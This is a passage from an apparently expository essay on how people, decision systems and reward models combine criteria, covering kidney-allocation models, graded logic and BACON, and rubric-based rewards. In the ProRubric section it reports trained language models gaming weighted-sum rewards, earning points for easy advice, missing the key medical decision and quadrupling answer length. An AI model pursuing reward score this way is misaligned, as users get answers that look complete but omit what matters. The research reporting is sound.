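Ana beats Ben on two of the three features, Ben beats Cleo on two, and Cleo beats Ana on two. The tallier therefore prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Cleo, and Cleo to Ana, and no set of scores can represent those preferences. Cousins and colleagues report that their model beat logistic regression and the neural network for every simulated decision-maker except the tallier, four of the five. They also call the second stage of their own model "tallying", but that stage adds up each patient's points rather than counting the features on which each patient is ahead.

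The model therefore represents some reported rules well, such as thresholds on a single feature, but excludes others that were at least as common in the interviews. It is reasonable to call the model "cognitively faithful" when a person scores each patient separately. When a person compares the patients feature by feature, the model can reproduce the choices but not the process.

### Whether people can report their own rule

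All of this assumes that people's descriptions of their reasoning are roughly correct. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe the processes behind their judgments and make up plausible explanations instead. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this for choices between homes to rent and between films. In three studies, people made 100 choices between options with nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered and which shortcuts they had used.

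People were good at reporting how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies with homes and 0.57 in the one with films. About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which made their weights easier to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other people who saw all of a person's choices, and were paid for accuracy, were worse at guessing the weights, which suggests that the choosers had some direct knowledge of how they chose.

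They were much worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Although the experimenters had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, only 35% to 47% named the method that best fitted their choices, compared with 17% for random guessing. This result is more relevant to anyone using self-reports to identify a combination rule. But the best-fitting method may not be the one they used. When people named a different method, it was on average about a sixth as probable as the best-fitting one, which is evidence against their report but not conclusive.

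People's reports of how they choose may be less reliable for kidney allocation than for homes. Many of the interviewees said that weighting each feature came closest to what they had done, but they could not give precise weights, only say which features mattered more. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend, and four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview. But Keswani and colleagues found that the reasons people gave while deciding were more informative than their later descriptions of a general strategy, so it may be better to ask people about each decision as they make it.

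In the larger study, the people who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. For the most consistent people, these ratings differed most from the importance of each feature in a model of their choices. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people relied on few features but named more. The gap could also come from the model. Someone who uses waiting time only to break ties would be right to mention it, but such ties are rare in random pairs, so a model would give waiting time little importance. Showing these people pairs that tie on the features they rely on most would test whether waiting time matters to them.

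## Decision systems said to reason as people do

Cousins and colleagues fitted their kidney model to individual people's choices before they called it cognitively faithful. Other developers claim, without such data, that a system reasons as people do. Dujmović, the computer scientist who introduced andness, presents *graded logic* as a mathematical model of commonsense human reasoning. Bai and colleagues built this logic into BACON, a program that learns decision trees from data. They compare BACON with five other ways of making AI decisions explainable and conclude that only BACON is aligned with human decision-making.

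### Logic Scoring of Preference

Dujmović's method for applying graded logic is called *Logic Scoring of Preference* (LSP). A team breaks a goal, such as choosing a laptop, into criteria it can measure and converts each measurement into a degree. Memory at or below an unacceptable minimum gets 0, for example, and memory at or above an ideal amount gets 1. The team then arranges the criteria in a tree. At each junction, a rule with its own weights and andness combines the incoming degrees and passes the result on.

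Bai and colleagues use the example of choosing a job. A weighted average first combines salary and benefits into a compensation score, so a high salary can make up for poor benefits. A soft "and" then combines compensation with how well the job matches the applicant's interests. Jobs that are good on both score higher, but a job that fails completely on one can still get some credit.

Suppose a job gets 0.9 for salary, 0.7 for benefits and 0.4 for interests. With equal weights, its compensation score is 0.8. For a soft "and" with equal weights and an andness $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 3/4, Dujmović (2024), in *Graded Logic*, blends an ordinary average with a stricter power mean:

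$$(3-4\alpha)\,\frac{x+y}{2} \;+\; (4\alpha-2)\left(\frac{x^{-0.72}+y^{-0.72}}{2}\right)^{-1/0.72}.$$

The soft "and" in the job example has a medium andness of 9/14, so the average contributes 3/7 of the result and the power mean 4/7. The average of 0.8 and 0.4 is 0.60 and their power mean is 0.54, which gives the job 0.57 overall. A job with 0.6 on all three criteria scores 0.60 and ranks higher, although an ordinary average of compensation and interests would tie the two jobs.

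The andness of a junction determines the role of its inputs. The table shows what would happen at five levels of andness to this job and to an equally well-paid job that doesn't interest the applicant at all.

| Andness | Role of the inputs | Dujmović's wording | Compensation 0.8, interests 0.4 | Compensation 0.8, interests 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mandatory | "must have all" | 0.40 | 0 |
| 9/14 | desired | "nice to have most" | 0.57 | 0.17 |
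| 7/14 | neutral | "nice to have" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5/14 | optional | "nice to have some" | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 0 | sufficient | "enough to have any" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Bai and colleagues treat inputs as mandatory when andness is at least 11/14 and as sufficient when it is at most 3/14. A 0 on a mandatory input makes the result 0, and a 1 on a sufficient input makes it 1.

A single junction can't make one input mandatory and the other optional, because a hard "and" makes both mandatory and a soft "and" makes neither mandatory. LSP therefore uses the mandatory input twice. If interests are essential and compensation is a bonus, the team averages the two and then joins that average to interests with a hard "and". A boring job then gets zero however well it pays, while an interesting unpaid job still gets a positive score.

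LSP trees can represent many of the patterns that the experiments found, including the average that most people used for legal claims, the minimum, and nested rules such as accuracy × (clarity + brevity). This flexibility makes it harder to test whether people reason with such trees, because almost any pattern in which the overall judgment rises with each criterion will resemble some tree.

### Evidence for graded logic

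Dujmović opens *Graded Logic and Aggregation*, the second part of the 2018 book *Soft Computing Evaluation Logic*, with Zimmermann's question about how human beings aggregate subjective categories, and promises an explicit answer. Dujmović argues that graded logic needs ten basic functions, including hard and soft versions of "and" and "or", and that each has a "proof of existence" in observable human reasoning.

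*On Selecting a Conjunction Operation in Probabilistic Soft Logic* (2016) illustrates the soft "and" with a university department that wants to hire someone who is a good researcher, a very good teacher and a good colleague. A candidate who meets only two of these requirements still has a reasonable chance, whereas a strict "and" would give that candidate a zero. The department may be using a soft "and", or it may have wanted all three and settled for the best person who applied. Even if the first explanation is right, one example can't show how often people use a soft "and" or which andness describes them.

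Šaletić's review of the field, *Graded Logics* (2024), doesn't settle this either. It places graded logic between classical and fuzzy logic, because graded logic contains all of classical logic and is itself contained in fuzzy logic. This ordering is based on which functions each logic includes, and people may use only a few of those functions.

Dujmović has reported experimental support for one detail, the border between soft and hard rules at an andness of 0.75. In 2022, Dujmović and Tomasevich published an experiment on how people combine criteria with some form of "and" (conjunctive aggregation). How much the experiment supports graded logic depends on who took part, what they judged and which andness fitted their answers. It was published three years before BACON, so it can't have tested the trees that BACON learns, and Bai and colleagues don't cite it.

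### How BACON learns a tree

In LSP, people design the tree, whereas BACON learns one from examples with known outcomes. BACON's tree is a chain that combines two features, joins a third to the result, then a fourth, and so on. Training adjusts the weight and andness of each join.

The order of the features matters, because those that join late tend to have more influence. If every join were an equally weighted average, the last feature would carry half of the total weight and the one before it a quarter. But 30 features can be arranged in about $2.65 \times 10^{32}$ orders, far too many to try. BACON therefore starts with a mixture of features in each position and adds random noise so that training explores different arrangements. Once the predictions are good enough, an algorithm turns these mixtures into a definite order, and further training adjusts only the weights and andness settings.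 A penalty on unequal weights pushes important features toward the end of the chain, which lets the user prune the others.

Bai and colleagues tested BACON on a standard set of 569 breast tumor samples, 212 of them malignant, each described by 30 measurements of cell nuclei. BACON achieved an accuracy of 98.07%, or 558 correct diagnoses. Other researchers have reported 99.89% with a combination of opaque models. Pruning left seven features. In the pruned tree, a very lenient "or" combines several measures of size with one measure of concavity, and a very strict "and" joins this group to the number of indentations in the outline of the nucleus. A sample therefore counts as malignant only if the nuclei have many indentations and score highly on at least one feature in the group.

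The reported accuracy may be somewhat too high, because BACON was probably scored on at least some of the samples it trained on. Bai and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, and the precision and recall they report at different cut-offs match counts over all 569 samples.

### What the "Yes" is based on

The claim about people appears in a table that compares BACON with a decision tree and four other methods. In the row for alignment with human decision-making, BACON gets a "Yes" and the others get a "No" because, according to a footnote, only BACON "explicitly aims at" such alignment. The row thus records what the developers intended, so a decision tree that reproduced a doctor's reasoning exactly would still get a "No".

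In the main text, Bai and colleagues support the "Yes" by citing LSP's emphasis on human reasoning and its record, which they describe as over 50 years of practical use. They also note that the breast cancer tree agrees with clinical knowledge, since malignant cells tend to be large and irregular. But one would expect any accurate model of these tumors to do the same. The labels in the data record which tumors were malignant, not how any doctor weighed size against irregularity, so a program could predict them perfectly without reasoning as any doctor does.

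The other experiments, which are in the appendices, don't involve human judgments either. In one, BACON learned to identify species of iris, and in another it recovered logical formulas from artificial data. The house-purchase experiment used a dataset of 2.2 million American properties, but the decisions to buy came from rules that the researchers had written. One rule was to buy any house with more than four bedrooms, more than three bathrooms and more than 3,000 square feet. BACON identified the right features and how they were connected, with an accuracy of 92.69%, and put the size threshold at about 3,450 square feet.

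This is useful evidence that BACON can recover a rule from decisions that follow one, much like the tests with simulated decision-makers in the kidney research. Bai and colleagues also found that BACON learns formulas dominated by "and" more easily than those dominated by "or". A researcher using BACON to study human decisions would have to check that a strict "and" in the result came from the people and not from this bias.

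BACON's current documentation still refers to "human-aligned logical aggregation patterns" but cites no test on people. The later results that Bai and colleagues list on the software's download page come from gallstone screening and ten disease datasets.

An appendix gives a more specific reason for marking decision trees "No". A decision tree splits cases at sharp thresholds, whereas people, according to Bai and colleagues, often work with degrees of satisfaction. People often do, but many shoppers and some people interviewed about kidney allocation used cut-offs, and a decision tree may describe them better than a smooth rule does.

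### How human the learned rules look

BACON's basic formula has some experimental support that Bai and colleagues don't mention. With equal weights and an andness of at least 0.75, it becomes

$$(xy)^k, \quad\text{where } k = \sqrt{\frac{3}{2-\alpha}} - 1.$$

This is the rescaled product, one of the two formulas that best fitted the mean ratings of green circles. The fitted power there was about 2/3, which corresponds to an andness of 0.92. (It also means that BACON departs from LSP, where an andness of 1 gives the minimum. At that setting, BACON's formula gives 0.42 to an answer that scores 0.55 on both accuracy and clarity.)

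The rules that BACON learned from the tumors are much more extreme. Bai and colleagues list the settings for all 29 joins in one unpruned network, which they trained for accuracy more than for explainability. Sixteen joins have an andness above 1.25, so they are stricter than the product. Ten have an andness below 0, which makes them more lenient than the maximum. Only three are between the minimum and the maximum, where most of the rules that fitted people's judgments lie. More than half of the joins could be pruned without affecting accuracy, but the rest show the same pattern. The simplified tree in the main text also consists of an extreme "or" and an extreme "and".

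With equal weights and an andness of 1.8, two inputs of 0.8 give an output of only 0.28. Dujmović has said that graded logic particularly needs experiments with human subjects on these extreme forms of "and" and "or".

Even so, the extreme settings don't prove that the tree is unlike a doctor's reasoning, because BACON's degrees aren't the doctor's. Before training, Bai and colleagues applied an S-shaped function that pushes extreme measurements toward 0 or 1, and they admit that it's unclear whether the results match human interpretation. If a doctor's degrees were the cubes of BACON's, 0.8 in BACON would be only about 0.5 to the doctor. A doctor who multiplied the two degrees would then reach a verdict of $(xy)^3$, where $x$ and $y$ are BACON's degrees. That rule has an andness of 1.81, even though the doctor used the ordinary product. Finding out how a doctor combines size and irregularity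 therefore requires asking the doctor how large and how irregular the cells are.

### Verdicts, structure and legibility

"Matches human reasoning" can mean that a system reaches the same verdicts as people, that it combines the criteria in the same way, or that people can follow its structure. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Developers who claim that a system reaches the same verdicts as people need a record of people's judgments and have to show that the system predicts new ones. They should also compare the system with a weighted sum, because a sum predicts well even when people don't combine criteria by adding. For the tumor diagnoses, the relevant figure would be how often BACON agrees with a pathologist, including on cases the pathologist gets wrong. A system that is right more often than the pathologist must disagree with some of those mistakes, so higher diagnostic accuracy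 can mean less agreement.

A decision system reasons as people do only if it combines criteria the way they do, and matching their verdicts isn't enough to show that. Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, study people who accept any option that meets a minimum number of criteria. Suppose someone accepts an option that meets at least two of three criteria, each scored 0 or 1. The rules "accept if $x + y + z$ is at least 2" and "accept if $xy + yz + xz$ is at least 1" both fit this person's choices perfectly, but each criterion contributes separately in the first rule, while only pairs of criteria count in the second. Kohli and Jedidi warn that when people's answers contain more errors, a standard statistical model can fit well and still give estimates that don't reflect how those people decided.

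Bai and colleagues report ten BACON trees for the tumor data, with accuracies from 97.36% to 98.95%. Two of them have the same accuracy, 97.72%, but share none of their five most important features. Bai and colleagues reply that the underlying logic is consistent, since the trees rely on large size and irregular shape. That is fair as a broad description, and the two equally accurate trees do both use measures of radius, area and concavity. But if ten trees fit the same diagnoses about equally well, we can't tell from the diagnoses which of them a doctor follows, if any.

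Researchers could test this directly by having pathologists rate the size and irregularity of cells in a varied set of images, then separately judge how likely each tumor is to be malignant. The most informative images would show large, regular cells, small, very irregular cells, or cells that are middling on both. In the main text's tree, large cells can't make up for a regular outline. If the pathologists consistently let size compensate, they aren't using that tree, even if its classifications are accurate.

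Showing pathologists the tree and asking whether they reason that way would be easier but less convincing, because the studies of rented homes and films suggest that people are poor at reporting how they combine criteria.

The case for BACON is strongest on readability, because the final tree is short, every step is an explicit formula, and a doctor can see which features are mandatory. But the claim that people can read the tree still needs evidence from readers. Researchers could give doctors the tree and some new cases and check whether they can predict the output, or plant an error in the tree and see who finds it. Bai and colleagues report no such study.

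In one of their own examples, they had a language model turn a tree into a report that is easy to read but gives one feature the wrong meaning. The report describes "radius2" as reflecting the radius of the nucleus. In this dataset, names ending in 2 refer to standard errors, so "radius2" measures how much the radius varies within a sample.

A readable rule may also exist when BACON fails to find one, although Bai and colleagues consider the failure a strong hint that none does. With the irises, BACON found rules for two species but none for the third, versicolor, whose petals are typically of middling length. "The petals are neither short nor long" is a readable rule, but BACON can't express it because a higher value of a feature can never lower the score. For the same reason, Bai and colleagues had to reverse every measurement by hand before training for the species with small flowers.

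### Value without psychological accuracy

LSP may be worth using even if nobody reasons that way. A hospital or a government often wants a policy that people can inspect, criticize and apply consistently, and people's unaided judgments may not provide one. A model that faithfully copied people's choices about who gets a kidney would also copy their inconsistency.

Dujmović describes an LSP score for deciding which of many patients should receive a donated liver. The tree combines medical, social and ethical factors and scores each patient separately. The government sets the goals, a doctor supplies the medical knowledge, and a specialist in decision methods builds the model. Someone who objects to a patient's score can point to the junction that lowered it and argue about whether the criterion there should be mandatory. That argument is about what the policy should be, so it doesn't matter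 whether a surgeon would have combined the factors the same way.

Scale is another reason not to demand psychological accuracy. Dujmović says problems with 150 to 600 criteria are among the more complex professional ones, and no person could combine that many degrees unaided. Dujmović argues that LSP extends ordinary reasoning beyond its natural limits by applying familiar steps many times.

The andness setting is also useful in practice. *Andness Directedness for t-Norms and t-Conorms* argues that decision tools need to be simple and that the degree of compromise between criteria is crucial to any decision. A committee that finds its scores too forgiving can raise the andness at one junction without learning new mathematics, though it should still check the effect on real options.

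Fifty years of use is reasonable evidence that organizations find LSP workable. It is weaker evidence that LSP leads to better decisions than a simple weighted average, because an average with sensible weights would also have served many of those organizations well. Showing an advantage would require comparing the outcomes of the two methods on the same decisions.

That record also comes from trees that people designed. When an LSP team makes a criterion mandatory, its members can explain why, and a critic can dispute the reason. BACON makes a feature mandatory because that setting helped reduce prediction error on the training data. Bai and colleagues recommend that experts review the result, and a user can fix the order of the features in advance. A doctor who reviews the breast cancer tree still has to decide whether indentations in the nucleus should be required for a diagnosis of malignancy,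 and the other nine trees are a good reason to question that requirement.

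## How reward models combine criteria

The most common kind of reward model is a neural network, usually a large language model, that learns from people's choices to give each answer a single score. An LSP tree has an explicit rule for combining criteria at every junction, but this kind of model has none. How it weighs accuracy against clarity is a by-product of training rather than a designer's choice.

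### One score and no stated rule

Raters' choices contain little information about the criteria behind them. Suppose one answer to a math problem gives the right result without any reasoning, and another gives good reasoning but a wrong result. If a rater picks the first, the data record only that choice. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that anyone who knows which criteria each answer meets can work out which one scores higher, but a preference doesn't reveal which criteria either answer met.

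Raters consider several criteria. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, raters also explained their choices. About 49% of the explanations contain words associated with correctness, about 50% with coherence, and 31% with verbosity. The real shares are probably higher, because a keyword search misses explanations that use other words. These percentages don't show how raters combined the criteria. A rater who mentions both correctness and verbosity may have traded one off against the other, or may have considered length only after finding both answers correct.

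### Weighted sums and rubrics

In 2024, two projects made the criteria explicit. HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, contains human ratings of answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Reward models trained on it predict the five ratings, and a weighted sum turns them into one score. ArmoRM, another reward model, predicts a longer list of attributes and uses a second network to set the weights based on the prompt. Safety can then count for more in a question about poisons than in one about cooking. For each prompt, though, the score is still a weighted sum, so a high rating on one attribute can make up for a low rating on another.

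Many developers have since moved from general attributes to rubrics written for each prompt. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such rubrics into a training signal and compared two ways of combining the criteria. The *explicit* method has the judge check each criterion separately and then calculates

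$$\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The *implicit* method shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for one rating from 1 to 10.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric's two essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. It also has three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends 300 milliequivalents but meets every other criterion gets 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. An answer that only meets the two essential criteria and avoids the pitfall gets 2.9/5.3 = 0.55. The explicit method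 gives a much higher score to the answer with the wrong dose.

Gunjal and colleagues found that the implicit method produced the best models overall, even though HealthBench, one of their two tests, itself adds up points. They call fixed weighted sums potentially "brittle". But with the implicit method, as with the single-score reward model, the judge's rule for weighing the criteria is unknown. Their comparison also rests on how well the trained models scored on benchmarks. They did check whether judges preferred a practitioner-approved answer to a deliberately altered version. Having the rubric helped judges of every size, but this check didn't compare the two combination rules.

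The weights seem to matter surprisingly little. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the trained model scored 38.8% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, compared with 37.2% with the labels.

*From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a paper on a Chinese search engine, compares a rubric-based reward model with people's judgments about which of two sets of search results was better. The two agreed on 79.3% of 2,000 pairs with weighted criteria and on 79.0% with equal weights, a difference of about six pairs. Agreement fell to 72.8% without the negative criteria and to 68.7% without a rubric. The choice of criteria mattered far more here than their weights, which is consistent with Dawes's argument that equal weights are often good enough.

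### When equal weights aren't equal

A criterion's weight in the formula isn't always its weight in practice, which also depends on how widely its scores range. Many developers use a judge's confidence as a graded score, which is the log of the probability the judge gives to "yes, the answer meets this criterion" minus the log of the probability it gives to "no". Some criteria are easier to judge than others, so the range of these scores can differ widely between criteria.

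Suppose a judge's score typically rises by 20 when an answer meets criterion A, but by only 4 for each of B and C. An answer that meets only A gains 20, while one that meets both B and C gains 8. Criterion A then counts five times as much as B, even though the formula weights them equally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these rises averaged about 22 for one small judge model, with a standard deviation of about 9.

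When Fan and colleagues rescaled each criterion with the true labels so that meeting it always added the same amount, the rankings got worse. The share of prompts for which the judge's scores put all the answers in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a criterion with a small range also magnifies the noise in its scores.

They therefore propose clipping the scores instead. For each prompt, their method divides all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster and finds the median of each. It raises any score below the lower median to that median, lowers any score above the higher median to that median, and then averages the scores. This prevents any single criterion from dominating the average. The table shows how often each of four ways of treating the scores ranked six answers to a prompt with 16 criteria in exactly the right order, using the stronger of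 two judges. The last column shows a model's score on a writing benchmark after training with each method, compared with 43.3 before training.

| Treatment of the judge's scores before averaging | Exactly right order | Writing score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 45.8 |
| Converted to yes or no | 17.2% | not tested |
| Converted to a probability | 36.1% | 48.5 |
| Clipped | 42.1% | 52.2 |

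None of these figures measures how well a method matches people's overall verdicts. Fan and colleagues define the right order by the number of criteria each answer meets, so the figures measure how well a method recovers that count from noisy scores. Weighting criteria by their official importance lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten settings. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that importance is an unreliable weight, but their right order counts every criterion equally, which puts importance weights at a disadvantage from the start.

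*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) borrows item response theory from educational testing, where a hard question may be more informative than an easy one. The researchers randomly divided each rubric in half and ranked the same answers with each half. On all four datasets, the two rankings agreed more closely when they used item response theory than when they added up points. That makes the reward less dependent on which criteria are in the rubric, but people might still rank the answers differently.

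### Gates and groups

Some developers have added rules to stop high scores on optional criteria from making up for failure on an essential one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a rule that replaces the weighted sum with a reward of zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. The answer with the wrong bicarbonate dose would therefore receive zero.

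This is a cut-off followed by trade-offs, the pattern Gilbride and Allenby looked for in people's camera choices. The developers adopted it because the rubric is meant to put essential criteria first, not because raters had been shown to judge answers this way. The second condition in particular seems unlike human judgment, because an answer that scores 0.9 on two essential criteria gets zero, while one that scores 0.5 and 1 keeps its weighted sum.

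Credit for one criterion can also depend on another. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) graph the dependencies among a prompt's criteria and use the graph to adjust the judge's scores before adding them. An answer that fails a prerequisite loses credit for whatever builds on it. This resembles the nested rule accuracy × (clarity + brevity), under which clarity adds nothing to the score of a wholly inaccurate answer.

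*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of combination rules. The researchers trained a small language model on medical questions several times, changing only how the reward combined the criteria in some runs. One rule divides the criteria into a few groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. It multiplies the yes-or-no results within each group, so a group counts only if the answer meets all its criteria, and then takes a weighted average across groups.

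The experiments measured coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each conversation, the kind of score the training is meant to raise. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and the training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. ProRubric, the proposed method, also rewrites each group of criteria as a single description and adds a condition under which the group fails.

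| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

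Replacing the weighted sum improved appropriateness by about 9 to 11 points, while changing the weights had no effect. Under a weighted sum, the model could earn points for easy advice and still miss the most important decision. Its answers became four times as long, but halving the length limit hardly improved appropriateness.

The table is much weaker evidence for a strict "and". One overall rating and partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing groups, and the researchers say they don't claim that a strict "and" is the better rule. Requiring an answer to meet every criterion also makes learning harder. When all the criteria were in a single group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the batches of answers to a prompt, so the model could learn nothing from those batches.

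All the trained models in the table also scored lower on appropriateness than the original model. A language model did the scoring, so the figures don't show what clinicians would think of the answers or how they would combine the criteria.

The results vary a lot by subject. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. On a benchmark of research questions, where broad coverage is part of the goal, the weighted sum did better than ProRubric. A rule chosen on the medical results alone could easily be wrong for another task.

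### Making a sum act like "and"

Developers who train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness often add the two scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) objects that a high helpfulness score can then make up for a low harmlessness score. Bradley–Terry scores also have no natural zero, so a score of 2 for harmlessness doesn't show whether an answer is harmless enough.

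Their solution is to compare each answer with a reference. An answer counts as "good" on a property if a rater would prefer it to the reference on that property. For harmlessness, the reference is a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it is the 85th percentile of the original model's answers to the prompt.

Let $m_i$ be the *margin* on property $i$, which is the answer's score minus the reference score. According to the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the answer is good on that property is

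$$\sigma(m_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m_i}}.$$

If the judgments about different properties are independent for a given answer, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the reward is

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma(m_i).$$

This is the *log-sigmoid transformation*. It uses a logarithm because developers usually penalize the model during training for moving too far from its original behavior. In theory, the best model under such a penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{u/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. When $\gamma = 1$, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and the model gives each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times the probability that it is good on every property.

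Take one answer that is far above the reference on helpfulness but well below it on harmlessness, and another that matches both references:

| Margins | Plain sum | Probability of being good on each | Probability of being good on both | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | **1** | 0.982 and 0.047 | 0.047 | −3.07 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | **0.25** | **−1.39** |

The uneven answer scores higher on the plain sum but lower after the transformation. Raising its first margin from 4 to 5 would add only 0.01 to its reward, while raising the second from −3 to −2 would add 0.92.

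The transformed reward is still an additive model. It acts like "and" because the curve is nearly flat well above the reference and nearly a straight line well below it, so the choice of reference matters. If the developers had set both references 5 points higher, the margins would be (−1, −8) and (−5, −5). The rewards would be −9.31 and −10.01, so the uneven answer would win again. When both answers are far below the references, the rule is close to a plain sum.

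The curve also changes training on a single property. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With $\gamma = 1$, training on the raw scores increases the probability of the second answer relative to the first about tenfold, while training on the transformed scores increases it by only about 1%. Wang and colleagues consider the smaller increase more sensible, because people would hardly notice the difference between two answers this good and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

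Multiplying the probabilities assumes they are independent, as it did for the unrelated thresholds of "tall" and "rich". This assumption would fail if, for example, raters who find an answer helpful are also more likely to consider it harmless. The probability of an answer being good on both criteria would then be higher than the product of the two separate probabilities.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's datasets of human choices, with about 44,000 examples for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. When other language models judged the results, training on the transformed sum improved the model more than training on the plain sum at every penalty strength tested. But the data contain separate choices for each property and no overall verdicts, so they can't show how people weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Wang and colleagues derived the rule from the goal of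 being good on every property. Irvine's participants rarely multiplied probabilities even when told that the elements of a claim were independent, which gives some reason to doubt that raters follow this rule.

### What drives raters' overall verdicts

Researchers have mostly studied raters by estimating how much each feature of an answer affects the overall preference. An early example, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023), found that overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error but under-represent factual errors and inconsistency. Raters also preferred more assertive answers, and assertiveness distorted their judgments of errors. A low weight for factuality may therefore mean that raters overlooked the mistakes rather than that they noticed them and didn't mind.

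In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) learned the features from the data instead of choosing them in advance. For each of seven preference datasets, they trained a small network to find 32 recurring differences between paired answers and had a language model describe them. They then estimated each feature's effect on the choices separately, holding the difference in length constant. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. In Anthropic's dataset, by contrast, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance by 14 points. A reward model trained on a mixture of such datasets has to fit the choices of raters who want different things.

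The large penalty for refusals could come from a heavy weight or from a cut-off. If users reject every refusal outright, good formatting shouldn't help a refusal, but under an additive model it would. Movva and colleagues estimated average effects and didn't test whether it does. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, where a cut-off on accuracy seems most likely.

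Ratings of individual answers contain more detail than choices between answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 29,347 ratings on a scale from 1 to 100, given by 1,396 people to answers from 21 language models. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. The same increase in relevance to the prompt was associated with a rating 3.7 points higher, in use of lists and headings with one 1.9 points higher, and in language typical of refusals with one 2.1 points lower.

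These features may stand in for qualities the raters cared about. Longer answers also got higher ratings for being factual and informative, so a rater who values information may reward length without meaning to. Raters' earlier statements about which qualities were important didn't predict how strongly they rewarded the text features meant to measure those qualities, but did predict higher ratings for models that other people considered strong on them. The estimated weights therefore depend on whether one measures text features or the qualities readers perceive.

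Chen and colleagues tested some interactions between a feature and the context. For example, length mattered more in conversations about controversial topics, and the penalty for refusals was smaller. But in the main analysis, each feature's effect doesn't depend on the answer's other features, so an irrelevant answer would gain as much from extra length as a highly relevant one.

### Tests for interactions and cut-offs

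One way to look for interactions and cut-offs is to assume almost nothing about the rule that combines the criteria. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) assumes only that a higher rating on one criterion never lowers the overall rating, which allows minimums, products and cut-offs as well as sums. In simulations, its method did about as well as linear regression when the true rule was a weighted sum, and much better when it was a minimum or a weighted product.

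They then applied it to Tripadvisor reviews, in which guests rate both the whole stay and aspects of the hotel, such as its rooms and location. The method predicted the overall ratings better than linear regression on every dataset. It removed up to 69% of the error that a better rule could eliminate, although this gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. Hotel guests therefore don't follow an exactly linear rule. But the method allows curves, interactions and cut-offs all at once, so the improvement alone doesn't show which of these the ratings contain.

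People may also combine criteria by different rules. Kitch and Shah used scores from a large machine-learning conference to estimate how reviewers as a group turn ratings for contribution, soundness and presentation into an overall score. Under a simplified model of the review process, nearly 16% of decisions would have changed if every reviewer had used the group's rule. Reviewers may sometimes have departed from that rule because of merits or flaws that the three ratings leave out.

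Even a long list of criteria can miss much of what people prefer. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, including decisions to accept scientific papers and votes for short stories. They scored the texts on criteria that a computer program could check or a language model could judge from a description, then trained a neural network to predict the judgments from those scores. In humor, creative writing and peer review, these criteria captured only 61% to 85% of the preference that a model trained on the full texts could predict. The network doesn't use an explicit rule to combine the scores, so we can't tell from these percentages how people weigh the criteria.

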